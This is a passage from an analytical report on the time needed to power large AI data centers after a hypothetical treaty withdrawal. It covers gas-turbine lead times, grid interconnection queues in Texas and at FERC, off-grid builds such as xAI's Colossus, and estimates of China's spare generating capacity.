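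A state could remove that commercial risk by guaranteeing to buy the turbines, but the extra output would still take years. Even though GE Vernova is expanding inside existing factories and has customers' deposits to pay for it, the company allows about four years to raise output from 20 GW to 30 GW.

### From delivery to power

A heavy-duty turbine can take 18 months to enter service after it leaves the factory, according to GE Vernova. An aeroderivative unit takes about six. Strazik gave the example of an aeroderivative turbine that ships 24 months before a heavy-duty one. The aeroderivative turbine would start producing power three years earlier.

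Turbines that ship in 2030 and 2031 will therefore start up mostly in 2032 and 2033. By the arithmetic above, a customer who signs at the end of 2026 would receive a turbine in December 2031 and have power in mid-2033, six and a half years after signing. Moving to the front of the factory's queue removes only the wait for delivery. Companies that can build gas plants are also scarce, and some customers are considering bringing in builders from Southeast Asia.

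Smaller machines can shorten the wait, and hired turbines did so at xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis.

### When a country needs no turbines

These constraints matter only to a country that needs new generation and chooses gas. A country with idle power plants can run its first clusters on those if the grid can deliver their output to the site. It would still need transformers and a grid connection, but no new turbines.

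Spare plants can also power new clusters until new turbines are running. Suppose a country adds 5 GW of AI clusters a year and orders turbines on the first day. If the turbines take six and a half years to produce power, the country needs about 32 GW of deliverable spare capacity to avoid a gap. If the government can move its orders to the front of the queue, so that delivery takes two years and installation another 18 months, about 18 GW is enough. Adding clusters twice as fast would double both figures, and growth in other electricity demand would raise them further.

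Cavada ranks China as the third-largest source of demand for gas turbines, after the United States and the Middle East, and attributes this to a policy of diversifying its power supply. China is therefore in the queue too, but its first clusters might not have to wait for turbines. If China can deliver its surplus power to them, a long queue would delay the countries responding to its withdrawal more than it would delay China.

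## Grid interconnection: which part is paperwork and which is construction

Even a campus that runs on existing power plants has to be connected to the grid. The developer has to get permission from the grid operator, and the local utility often has to build a substation or a line. In the most crowded parts of Europe, this can take ten years. A government could grant the permission in a day, but the utility would still have to build any new substation or line. The time state control could save therefore depends on how much of the wait is procedure.

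### Two queues

Grid operators keep two waiting lists. The generation queue lists power plants and batteries whose owners want to connect, and the large-load queue lists big users such as data centers. ERCOT, which runs most of Texas's grid, had 421 GW in its generation queue in June 2026 (Wilson 2026, *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*). ERCOT (2026) reported the same month that its large-load queue held more than 438 GW, nearly 90 percent of it from data centers.

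The two lists' total of 859 GW isn't meaningful, because one list is supply and the other is demand. The 17 GW difference between them isn't a measure of the shortage either. Renewables and batteries make up 87 percent of the Texas generation queue, according to Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026), and they can't run at full output around the clock as a data center does. Some campuses are on both lists, since ERCOT studies a new load and the new power plant beside it separately. Developers will also abandon many of the projects on both lists.

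The generation queue delays a data center only if the region needs new power plants to supply it. Carbon Direct found that plants in the parts of Texas and PJM where data centers are growing fastest wait three to four years, and that gas plants wait less than other types.

Changes in the size of this queue can be misleading. PJM's queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, but PJM had stopped taking new requests in 2022 while it worked through a backlog. When it resumed, 715 projects totaling more than 200 GW qualified for the first round of studies. Nationwide, developers have withdrawn or operators have terminated over 1,800 GW of projects that joined queues since 2020. Wilson warns against treating such queues as a forecast of construction.

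### From application to power

A data center goes through the large-load queue. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes the steps ERCOT followed until July 2026, while it still studied requests one at a time.

A developer whose site will draw 75 MW or more applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines. The application gives the peak demand, the starting date and a schedule for reaching full power. The company and ERCOT then agree on which studies the project needs and which other proposed loads to include in them.

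The company's engineers simulate the grid with the new load attached. A steady-state study shows whether any line or transformer would overload, first with everything working and then with a component out of service. Stability studies show whether the grid would settle after a sudden fault. A short-circuit study checks whether protective equipment could handle the surge of current during a fault. Some sites also need a study of slow electrical oscillations, which can damage generators.

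An ordinary connection requires the grid to be able to serve the load in every hour of the year. A few congested hours can therefore block a site where the grid has room the rest of the time, as Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*.

ERCOT had ten business days to review a draft study, could take 20 more, and then had ten to review the final version. The reviews therefore added four to eight weeks to the time the company spent on the studies. Incomplete data from developers adds to the delay. ERCOT (2026) reported in August that it had reviewed 290 of the computer models that developers submit to show how their sites will behave on the grid. About 18 percent were acceptable the first time.

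The larger problem was that studies had to be repeated. Suppose a line has room for 1,500 MW and two developers each request 1,000 MW. Either project would fit on its own. Once the first developer signs an agreement, engineers must include that project in the second one's study, which then shows a shortfall of 500 MW and a need for a new line. If the first developer drops out, the second project fits and its study is wrong again. Many requests in Texas are for a gigawatt or more, so adding or removing one can change the results for its neighbours. ERCOT found that new projects could invalidate the studies of projects much further along, which then had to wait to be restudied.

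Someone has to pay for the construction work listed in the studies. In Texas, the developer must provide money or financial security for the equipment that connects its site. The cost of upgrades deeper in the network is harder to assign because other customers use them too. Utilities usually spread such costs across all customers' bills, according to *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist for the think tank CSIS. If the data center never opens, those customers may be left paying for an unneeded line.

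After ERCOT approved the studies, the developer had 180 days to sign the agreements, post the security and tell the company to start work. ERCOT could cancel projects that missed this deadline. The company generally started building only after it had all three, so the construction time came on top of the study time.

The amount of construction depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has. If the nearest substation has enough, the site may need only transformers, switchgear and a short line. If the region's lines are already full, it may need a new transmission line. Such lines typically take four to eight years to develop in advanced economies, according to Wu and colleagues. The data center itself is usually finished long before the line is.

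The last step is approval to energize, or switch on. ERCOT adds the site to the model its operators use to run the grid, checks the site's measuring equipment and includes the site in a quarterly stability assessment. Sites in the August 1, 2026 assessment were expected to start up in the first quarter of 2027, five to eight months later. A site that misses an assessment date waits another three months.

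ERCOT also tests how the site would respond to a voltage dip. Data centers have tended to disconnect during ordinary disturbances, and if many did so at once, the grid would suddenly have far more generation than demand. A site that passes may start at reduced power and draw more as the utility completes each upgrade.

### Current waits

The longest waits are in Europe's established data-center hubs, where the networks are congested and need substantial reinforcement. Wu and colleagues put the wait there at up to ten years. Majkut and colleagues put it at up to seven years in some regions of the United States. A site near a strong substation could connect much sooner.

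PJM's wait is harder to estimate because its rules for large loads are incomplete. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered PJM to answer the charge that its rules don't sufficiently cover how these customers apply to connect or how engineers study them (Akin Gump, *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development*, 2026). Northern Virginia, the best-known data-center hub in PJM's territory, also faces local opposition.

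In Texas, ERCOT replaced one-by-one studies with a joint study of all eligible projects, starting with a group called Batch Zero. Developers had to submit their technical documents by July 10, 2026. ERCOT planned to tell them in spring 2027 how much power each could have, require proof of commitment by June, and publish a final plan of the necessary works in the fall. On this published timetable, the paperwork takes about 15 months, though projects in the batch had already completed some studies. Projects that didn't qualify can't apply for the next batch until summer 2027.

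### What the Texas queue contains

The Texas grid has never supplied more than 85.5 GW at once. Its large-load queue held 38 GW in September 2022, according to *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, lli-radar's compilation of ERCOT slides. By November 2025 it held 226 GW, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) gives an estimate of 474 GW for August 2026.

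Very little of the capacity in the queue is in use. ERCOT's March *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counted 9,042 MW approved to switch on. The approved sites drew 3,883 MW, measured as the sum of each site's peak for the month. lli-radar calculates that these figures were 2.2 and 0.9 percent of the queue at the time.

The percentages make the process look more selective than it is. ERCOT had just received 137 requests for about 140 GW, some of it not due until 2036, so those sites would not be running yet. Approved sites also take time to fill with machines.

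Developers will probably never build most of what they have requested. A company that needs one 500 MW campus can apply at five sites and build at whichever gets power first, which puts 2,500 MW in the queue. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* attributes many of the requests to large technology companies shopping around this way. Others come from speculators who hope to sell a site once it has a connection. Long waits encourage both, because applying early costs little compared with being late. The extra applications then lengthen the wait. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that ERCOT's old system, designed for a queue of 40 to 50 projects, had to handle 225 new requests.

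Batch Zero is meant to filter these out. Depending on their category, developers must show that they control the site, confirm that they have a customer and have dealt with equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, and disclose any similar requests. The filter seems to work. About 44 GW of projects qualified in the territory of Oncor, a large Texas utility, and Utility Dive reports that the criteria narrowed the company's list of immediate projects.

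On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the connection process, and ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study the same day. ERCOT also stopped approving large data centers and cryptocurrency sites to switch on. Seventeen of these sites, with a planned demand of 6.6 GW within five years, had completed every ERCOT step except that approval.

ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Its report is due on December 10 and the state's utility commission meets a week later, so the pause will last at least four and a half months. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Much of that demand would not have been ready to connect in 2026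 even without the audit.

### Federal reforms

The federal government has been trying to speed up connections. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting users of more than 20 MW. The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of public comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). On June 18, 2026, FERC responded with six "show cause" orders, one for each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction, which excludes ERCOT.

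A show-cause order requires its recipient to justify its rules or propose better ones. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that these orders do not themselves change any operator's rules. The operators had 60 days to answer, so their replies were due almost ten months after Wright's directive. They could ask for a pause of up to 90 days to work out changes with their members, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

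FERC has five aims: faster studies, fairer allocation of costs, clear rules for data centers with their own power plants, new services for customers who can reduce their demand, and quicker studies of power plants near large loads. Majkut and colleagues compared the six operators' existing rules with each aim. The rules looked adequate in only 6 of the 30 comparisons, and no operator met all five aims.

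The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which serves the central plains, came closest. It has a separate study track for large loads, another for power plants built near them, and a service for customers who accept interruptions. This shows that an operator can create fast tracks under existing law. At least two of the six still put large loads through general procedures that can't handle the current growth in demand.

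Cost allocation was the weakest area. Only PJM and SPP might meet FERC's standard, and FERC can't settle this alone because state regulators decide how utilities recover their spending from customers. Majkut and colleagues expect a "multiyear, piecemeal modernization" of the rules. The Texas audit shows that when several authorities share control, a government can stop connections much more easily than it can speed them up. Abbott halted approvals with one order, while Wright's directive had to pass through FERC, the grid operators and their members before any rule changed.

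Reforms of the generation queue are older and have had clearer effects. In 2023 FERC told operators to study power plants in groups, demand deposits and penalise developers who withdraw. California's queue has since halved to 182 GW, but ERCOT's grew by 176 GW over the same three years. Even where a queue has shrunk, the remaining plants don't necessarily connect sooner.

### Local refusal

A project can pass every study and still fail because its neighbours don't want it. Majkut and colleagues say public opposition to data centers is mounting. As part of the Texas audit, ERCOT has also asked developers how their projects affect local communities.

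Opposition has also reached Northern Virginia, the industry's main hub. DCD reports that the Loudoun County board voted in September 2026 to pause new data center applications. A developer who loses a site this way has to find another and apply again, so one local vote can add a new round of studies to the wait.

Opposition and the dispute over costs reinforce each other. Majkut and colleagues cite wholesale electricity price increases of up to 267 percent near data centers. Residents who expect to pay for a campus through their bills have a good reason to vote against it.

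### Four parts of the wait

The time between application and power has four parts, and a government order would affect each differently.

| Part of the wait | Known durations | What a government order could do |
|---|---|---|
| Study backlog | About 15 months for Batch Zero; four to eight weeks for ERCOT's review of one project | Put one project first, or skip its study and accept the risk |
| Disputes over who pays | Up to 180 days to sign and post security in Texas; years to change the rules | Decide who pays |
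| Local consent | No fixed length; a refusal can end the project | Overrule the refusal |
| Physical works | 128 weeks on average for a power transformer; four to eight years for a new line | Move the transformer order forward, but not shorten the building work |

A site that needs only transformers and a short line would get power after about 44 months if 15 months of paperwork were followed by the average 128-week wait for transformers. A government could cut this to about 17 months by finishing the study in three months, imposing a decision on costs and consent, and moving the transformer order to the front of the queue, because most of the wait in this case is procedure and queueing.

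If the same site needs a new transmission line, the total wait is five to nine years. Rushing the study saves only one year. The government could save more by overruling objections along the route, because the line's four to eight years include planning and permits as well as construction. In China, where the state controls the route and the builder, the same work may take much less time.

Skipping the study altogether would save only a few more months, and operators would discover any overloaded line or unstable voltage only after the data center was running. A government in a hurry might accept that risk for one site, but with twenty large sites on the same network, it would risk blackouts that could also stop the clusters it had already built.

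Giving one customer priority affects the others for longer on a power line than in a factory. A transformer maker that serves one customer early can serve the others a few weeks later. But a line with 1,500 MW of spare capacity can't supply two 1,000 MW campuses at once, so the second has to wait for new construction or take power from another user. A state that wanted its first clusters running quickly would therefore put them where existing lines have spare capacity, even if the land or fibre-optic links were better elsewhere.

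## Building before the grid connection arrives

Some private companies have stopped waiting for a grid connection. They reuse old buildings, generate power on site and take whatever the utility can spare in the meantime. The best-known example is Colossus, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024.

### Colossus

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* puts the construction time at 122 days, against the 24 months that others had told the company to expect. Satellite images roughly support this. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the first visible work to April 24, 2024, and the first 100,000 chips to September 2, which is 131 days later. xAI then doubled the cluster, in 92 days by its own count. But it also gives 276 days for the whole project, 62 more than the two periods together, so it seems to have left out about two months between them.

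The company saved time on the building by converting a former Electrolux factory, but getting power was harder. The first 100,000 chips needed an estimated 139 MW of IT power, or about 195 MW with cooling and losses. In July 2024, the city utility's map of the site showed only one existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The larger substation was still not quite connected in March 2025, so on-site generation probably supplied most of the power for the first six months.

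Mobile gas generators began to arrive at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis in June 2024, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile based on satellite images and public documents. By spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by a data-center services company, puts their combined output at 420 MW. It also reports that xAI built the 150 MW substation in 97 days, compared with the usual two and a half years. The 97 days cover only part of the wait, because about eight months passed between the utility's map and the last stage of connection.

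Large batteries steady the supply during training, when thousands of chips pause and resume together and their demand can jump within milliseconds. Gas turbines can change their output by only 10 to 15 percent a minute, while lithium-ion batteries respond in about a tenth of a second (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026, *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*). Colossus has 119 Tesla battery units that together can deliver about 120 MW.

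The utility was supplying 150 MW by May 2025. Satellite images from February 2026, 17 months after the first chips started, show the substation for another 150 MW connected. As grid power arrived, xAI removed most of the turbines and kept 12.

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $5.3 billion for the first 100,000 chips and $12.9 billion for the 340 MW now installed. The gas turbines also affected neighbours, because they emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Operators normally need an air permit for such turbines. xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines when the photographs showed 35, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a clear violation. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and in July 2025, when the cluster had been running for ten months, it got approval for 15 permanent ones.

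### Colossus 2: announced and measured power

xAI started a much larger site in Memphis in early 2025. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* dates the project to March 7, when the company bought a warehouse of a million square feet. By August 22 the site had 119 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW.

As of May 2026, Colossus 2 had no grid supply. Its electricity came from a former power plant site just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where Cleanview counted 59 mobile turbines totaling about 1.3 GW. Mississippi's environmental regulator treats turbines on trailers as temporary and exempts them from permits for up to a year. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests that xAI may have chosen the location for faster approval.

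The Southern Environmental Law Center disputes the exemption, arguing that a turbine on a trailer is still stationary under federal law because it can't drive itself. In April 2026 it joined the civil rights group NAACP and the environmental group Earthjustice in a lawsuit over the turbines. In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The US Justice Department has since intervened to keep the plant running, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by Measured AI.

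In January 2026 Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but satellite images showed only enough cooling for about 350 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI now estimates that IT power was 239 MW at the time, rising to 490 MW by early April and 946 MW by mid-June. These estimates are based partly on the chip counts in SpaceX's share prospectus and are consistent with the visible cooling equipment and turbines.

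Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW by the end of November, which makes the site the largest known AI data center. Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW for early 2027.

Musk may have meant a gigawatt of power for the whole site, not just for IT. Even by that measure, Colossus 2 didn't reach a gigawatt until some time between early April and mid-June 2026, three to five months after the announcement. That was still very fast, 13 to 16 months after land clearing began.

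The first two clusters were built quickly, yet a draft of SpaceX's prospectus put their construction cost at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. That figure must exclude the chips, since computing hardware usually costs about $30 million per megawatt.

### How long other American sites take

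Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, most of them in the United States. It dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or from local permits. It usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. It estimates power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, or from the outdoor cooling equipment if the number of chips is unknown. It warns that a site's real cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate because fan speeds vary. About 80 percent of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

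Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power. All of these durations were projections, because Epoch AI expected the first site to reach a gigawatt in January 2026. Four of them can be checked against later estimates. The table converts IT power to total power using Epoch AI's usual multipliers, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for the two sites below it.

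| Site | Land clearing | 1 GW, as forecast in November 2025 | 1 GW, on later estimates | Time from land clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | February 2026 | April to June 2026 | 13 to 16 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | May 2024 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 29 months |
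| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | – | May 2026 | Probably not yet reached | – |

All four sites missed their forecasts, three of them by two to four months. Prometheus was further behind, with 471 MW of IT power in early October, and Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) projects that it won't pass 1,000 MW until the third quarter of 2028. The Abilene date is less certain than the others because Oracle has given no date for the last two buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) bases its estimate on the progress of earlier ones.

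These times are shorter than the full time to power because they leave out everything that happened before land clearing began. At Abilene, a 200 MW substation, enough for the first two buildings, had stood on the site since 2022, two years before clearing started. Ten gas turbines were also in place or under construction by September 2025, while the 1 GW substation did not look complete until July 2026.

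On-site gas power has become common. At least three of OpenAI's seven American Stargate sites will use it to avoid the grid-connection queue, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. In Ohio, Meta has put up five large tents for chips in a few months, whereas its first five permanent buildings took two to three years. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that two off-grid gas plants of 200 MW each, built to power the tents, were nearly complete after about a year of construction.

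### The substitutes compared

Ghosh and colleagues describe how a developer could build in phases while waiting for the slowest equipment. In the first phase, which takes about 24 months, small gas turbines and batteries supply the halls at 13,200 or 34,500 volts, so the campus needs no large power transformer. The developer installs the main transformer and high-voltage breakers by about month 36, but the site still runs on its own power. The grid connection arrives between months 48 and 60, and some of the turbines then become backup.

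The plan allows for lead times of 36 to 52 months for the main transformers, longer than the 128-week average in Wood Mackenzie's survey. A transformer that took 52 months would miss the second phase, but that wouldn't matter if it arrived before the grid connection, because the campus doesn't use it until then.

| Substitute | Lead time | Cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines, bought new | 18 to 24 months | 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour from a plant of 10 to 20 MW, and less from a larger one | 30 to 60 MW each |
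| Solar panels with batteries | About 24 months for the whole system | 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in West Texas, 61 cents at a foggy site in northern California | About 4 acres for each megawatt of panels |
| Batteries alone | 9 to 15 months | $40 to $60 per kilowatt-hour of storage | A few hours of supply |
| Demand that drops at grid peaks | No new equipment, but the grid operator has to agree | Delayed computing | A quarter of the load for three hours, in one demonstration |

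Nearly all of the turbines' lead time is spent waiting for the factory to produce them. One 30 MW model comes on trailers and can be ready within a day of reaching the site, and a 60 MW model takes about a month to install. A developer who rents an existing turbine can therefore avoid almost all of the wait, as xAI did.

Gas engines, which work like large car engines, produce only 5 to 18 MW each but start faster than turbines and follow changes in demand better. Ghosh and colleagues suggest running them beside turbines so that developers don't depend only on turbine deliveries. Their example uses six turbines and twenty engines to produce 340 MW. A gigawatt would take about 18 turbines and 60 engines, all of which need fuel, maintenance and an air permit.

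Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They widen the choice of suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027 Why It's Real* tracks more than 30 makers of turbines, engines and fuel cells.

Solar power needs neither fuel nor a turbine, but it takes a lot of land. Even in sunny places, panels average about a quarter of their rated output, so a gigawatt of constant demand needs at least 4 GW of panels. At about 4 acres per megawatt, they would cover about 25 square miles. The site also needs enough batteries to run through its longest cloudy spell, so costs can differ threefold between two places with the same yearly sunshine.

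A campus with flexible demand still needs a grid connection, but it may get one sooner. A data center that can cut its demand in the few congested hours may be able to connect where the grid could not serve an ordinary one. Ghosh and colleagues cite an estimate that grids could offer new data centers 1.6 to 4.1 times as much power if the data centers accepted 99.6 percent availability.

A developer gains much less if the operator insists on firm supply and the developer asks for a smaller connection. Butt, Fatima and Li (2026), in *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, calculated how far on-site solar panels and batteries could shrink the connection. With a budget of $100 million, the reduction was about 6 percent for a data center with steady demand and 13.3 percent for one whose demand followed the time of day. The lower figure is closer to what a training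 cluster would achieve, because AI training runs at a steady load. Letting 5 percent of the work wait for an hour added little to the reduction, but it cut the batteries needed under a $10 million budget by two thirds.

### What speed is worth

All of these substitutes usually cost more per unit of electricity than the grid. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) asked whether the time saved is worth the extra cost. They modelled a training site with 100,000 H100 chips and a peak load of about 131 MW at each of 4,317 locations across the continental United States. For each, they compared a grid connection with an off-grid gas plant and two off-grid solar plants with batteries, one that converted the power to alternating current and one that kept it as direct current throughout. Each off-grid design had to meet the full load in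 at least 99 percent of hours.

In the model, solar takes 24 months to build. Gas takes 48 months, with a 36-month wait for the turbine followed by 12 months of construction that can't start until it arrives. For the grid, the model uses each region's median wait for new power plants, which is between two and a half and five years.

Every hour without power then counts as lost computing, at $2.40 per chip, the market rent for an H100. The adjusted cost of electricity is

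(capital cost + running cost + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered,

with all future amounts discounted at 7 percent a year.

Waiting for a grid connection loses far more in computing than it saves on electricity. At $2.40 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips provide about $2.1 billion worth of computing a year. Running the site at its full 131 MW for a year would cost about $310 million with West Texas solar power at 27 cents per kWh, or $63 million at Houston's grid price of 5.5 cents. A year of delay therefore costs about as much as paying the extra for solar for eight and a half years.

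Before Newkirk and colleagues adjusted costs for speed, the grid was generally cheapest. After the adjustment, direct-current solar was cheapest at 85 percent of locations and the grid at the other 15 percent. When they assumed that gas plants could start within three years, solar's share fell to about 55 percent, while gas was cheapest at 35 percent and the grid at 9 percent. At the median location, solar was cheaper than the grid if an hour of chip time was worth more than $1.61.

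The case for speed is stronger than the case for solar. In the model, gas plants wait 36 months for turbines, but Ghosh and colleagues put the wait for small ones at 18 to 24 months. With the same 12 months of construction afterwards, a gas plant with small turbines would start in 30 to 36 months, which matches or beats the model's fast case. The model also excludes rented turbines, which worked in Memphis. The direct-current design needs some protective equipment that manufacturers don't yet sell, and the model assumes that developers can get the land without delay. However, it omits the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

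The calculation also assumes that the developer has all 100,000 chips from the first day. A developer whose chips arrive in the third year loses nothing if the power also arrives then. For a state leaving a treaty, the value of fast power would depend on how many chips it had waiting for power.

Judging by actual prices, $2.40 may be too low. It works out to about $16 billion a year per gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis reports prices of up to $50 billion for large blocks of computing available soon. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites. A month earlier, SpaceX had agreed to buy mobile gas turbines for about $2 billion, less than seven weeks of those payments.

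### When many buyers want the same substitutes

Average lead times describe ordinary buyers, and some buyers can build faster. A grid connection for a large campus can take four or five years, but xAI had its first cluster running in four months without any government powers. It had money, an empty factory and a willingness to run turbines before it had permits for them. A state that withdrew from the treaty could match all of that, and so could companies in the countries responding to the withdrawal. Finke's proposal for a treaty notice period draws on this four-month build, but the cluster used 139 MW of IT power, well below a gigawatt.

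xAI also had the advantage of being early. It was the first large data center developer to rely on its own generation, in Cleanview's account, and many others have since copied it. Rented turbines come from a limited stock of machines that somebody has already built. The first customers can have them within weeks, but once the stock is out on hire, the next customer has to wait for a factory like everyone else. Newkirk and colleagues expect continued construction to use up both the rental turbines and the spare capacity at existing power plants.

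One customer can already take much of this market. xAI accounts for 1,140 MW, or 67 percent, of the order book of about 1,700 MW at Solaris, its main turbine rental company. Twenty one-gigawatt campuses supplied the same way as Colossus 2 would need about 900 mobile turbines, equivalent to the order books of a dozen companies like Solaris.

xAI itself has had trouble moving beyond temporary machines. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent generators for Southaven, with a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW, but none was in place by mid-May, and the company had added about 500 MW of temporary turbines since March. It has also ordered five heavy-duty turbines from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility, for a total of 1.9 GW. New small turbines take 18 to 24 months even at today's level of orders. If several governments and their largest companies all ordered them in the months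 after a treaty withdrawal, most of the buyers would wait longer than that.

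## What spare generating capacity means, and how much China has

China's idle power plants could run its first AI clusters without new turbines, but estimates of its spare capacity range from about 60 GW to more than 1,200 GW. The estimates differ mostly because people count different things. Much of China's new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night, when AI clusters still need power.

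### Installed, firm and deliverable capacity

Installed capacity, or nameplate capacity, is what a country's power plants would produce if they all ran at their rated output. They never all do, because some are under repair or short of fuel, rivers run low, and wind and sunshine vary. Firm capacity is the part that grid operators can count on when demand is highest.

Analysts estimate firm capacity by multiplying the installed capacity of each type of plant by a percentage called a capacity credit. *A regional analysis of excess capacity in China's power systems* (Lin, Kahrl and Liu, 2018) uses credits of 100 percent for coal, gas and nuclear plants, 55 percent for hydropower, 30 percent for solar and 10 percent for wind. The researchers also subtract the electricity that plants use themselves, about 5 percent at a coal plant. They used typical North American credits because they knew of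 no analysis of capacity credits for China.

The reserve margin compares firm capacity with the highest demand of the year:

reserve margin = (firm capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

Operators need some margin because plants fail and forecasts go wrong, so not all of it is free for new users.

Take an invented grid with 200 GW of installed capacity, where demand peaks at 70 GW at six o'clock on a January evening.

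| Type of plant | Installed, GW | Share available that evening | Firm, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and gas | 70 | 90% | 63 |
| Hydropower | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Wind | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Solar | 70 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 200 | – | 77 |

This grid has 130 GW to spare by nameplate capacity, a margin of 186 percent, but 7 GW on that January evening, a margin of 10 percent. If the operator holds back 4 GW in case a large plant fails, 3 GW is left for new users. At noon in June, solar farms might add 45 GW, and the operator would be reducing output at other plants.

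Deliverable capacity can be smaller still. If the lines to a site can carry only 1 GW more, a 3 GW campus there gets 1 GW.

Chinese officials and analysts often cite running hours instead, which are a year's output divided by installed capacity. A plant that averages half its rated power over the 8,760 hours of a year has 4,380 running hours. Plants with low running hours are often idle, but they may still be needed when demand peaks. Lin and colleagues warn that coal plants can have low running hours on a grid with a lot of hydropower, wind or solar, even if the grid has no excess capacity.

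### Estimates for China

At the end of October 2026, China had 4,160 GW of installed capacity, including 1,330 GW of solar and 710 GW of wind, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦* (2026), a Chinese business daily's report of official data. National demand peaked in August at a record 1,560 GW, according to the energy regulator's release, 国家能源局's *8月份全社会用电量再破万亿，负荷创历史新高* (2026). Nameplate capacity therefore exceeded peak demand by 167 percent.

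The best-known claim is in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), where David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, says China's reserve margin has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent. If he means firm capacity, that is hard to reconcile with the official data. Without wind and solar, China has about 2,120 GW, only 36 percent more than the August peak. For an 80 percent margin, every other plant would have to run at full power and wind and solar would have to supply a third of their rated output at the peak, which they might do on a sunny afternoon but not on a winter evening.

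The word "never" is also too strong, because the margin in 2014 was about 65 percent by nameplate capacity, based on data from Lin and colleagues. They calculated a firm margin of 28 percent.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, which would be three times the expected needs of all the world's data centers, according to Murtaugh (2025), in *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*. Its analysts call this "effective" spare capacity, so they presumably discount wind and solar. Their forecast depends on demand, which is hard to predict. Lin and colleagues' highest scenario had China using 8,295 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, but it used 10,370 TWh, according to 王 and 黄 (2026), in *电改持续深化，电力设备需求有望延续高景气*, a stockbroker's report.

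Lin and colleagues' method gives a rough estimate for this winter. The China Electricity Council, the industry's association, expects about 4,300 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2026 (廖 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). About 1,600 GW of this would burn fossil fuels, half of the total would be wind and solar, and the remaining 550 GW or so would be mostly hydropower and nuclear. After using some of their own power, the fossil plants would provide 1,520 GW. Applying the hydropower credit to the whole 550 GW gives another 300 GW. Wind adds 70 GW, and solar adds nothing after dark.

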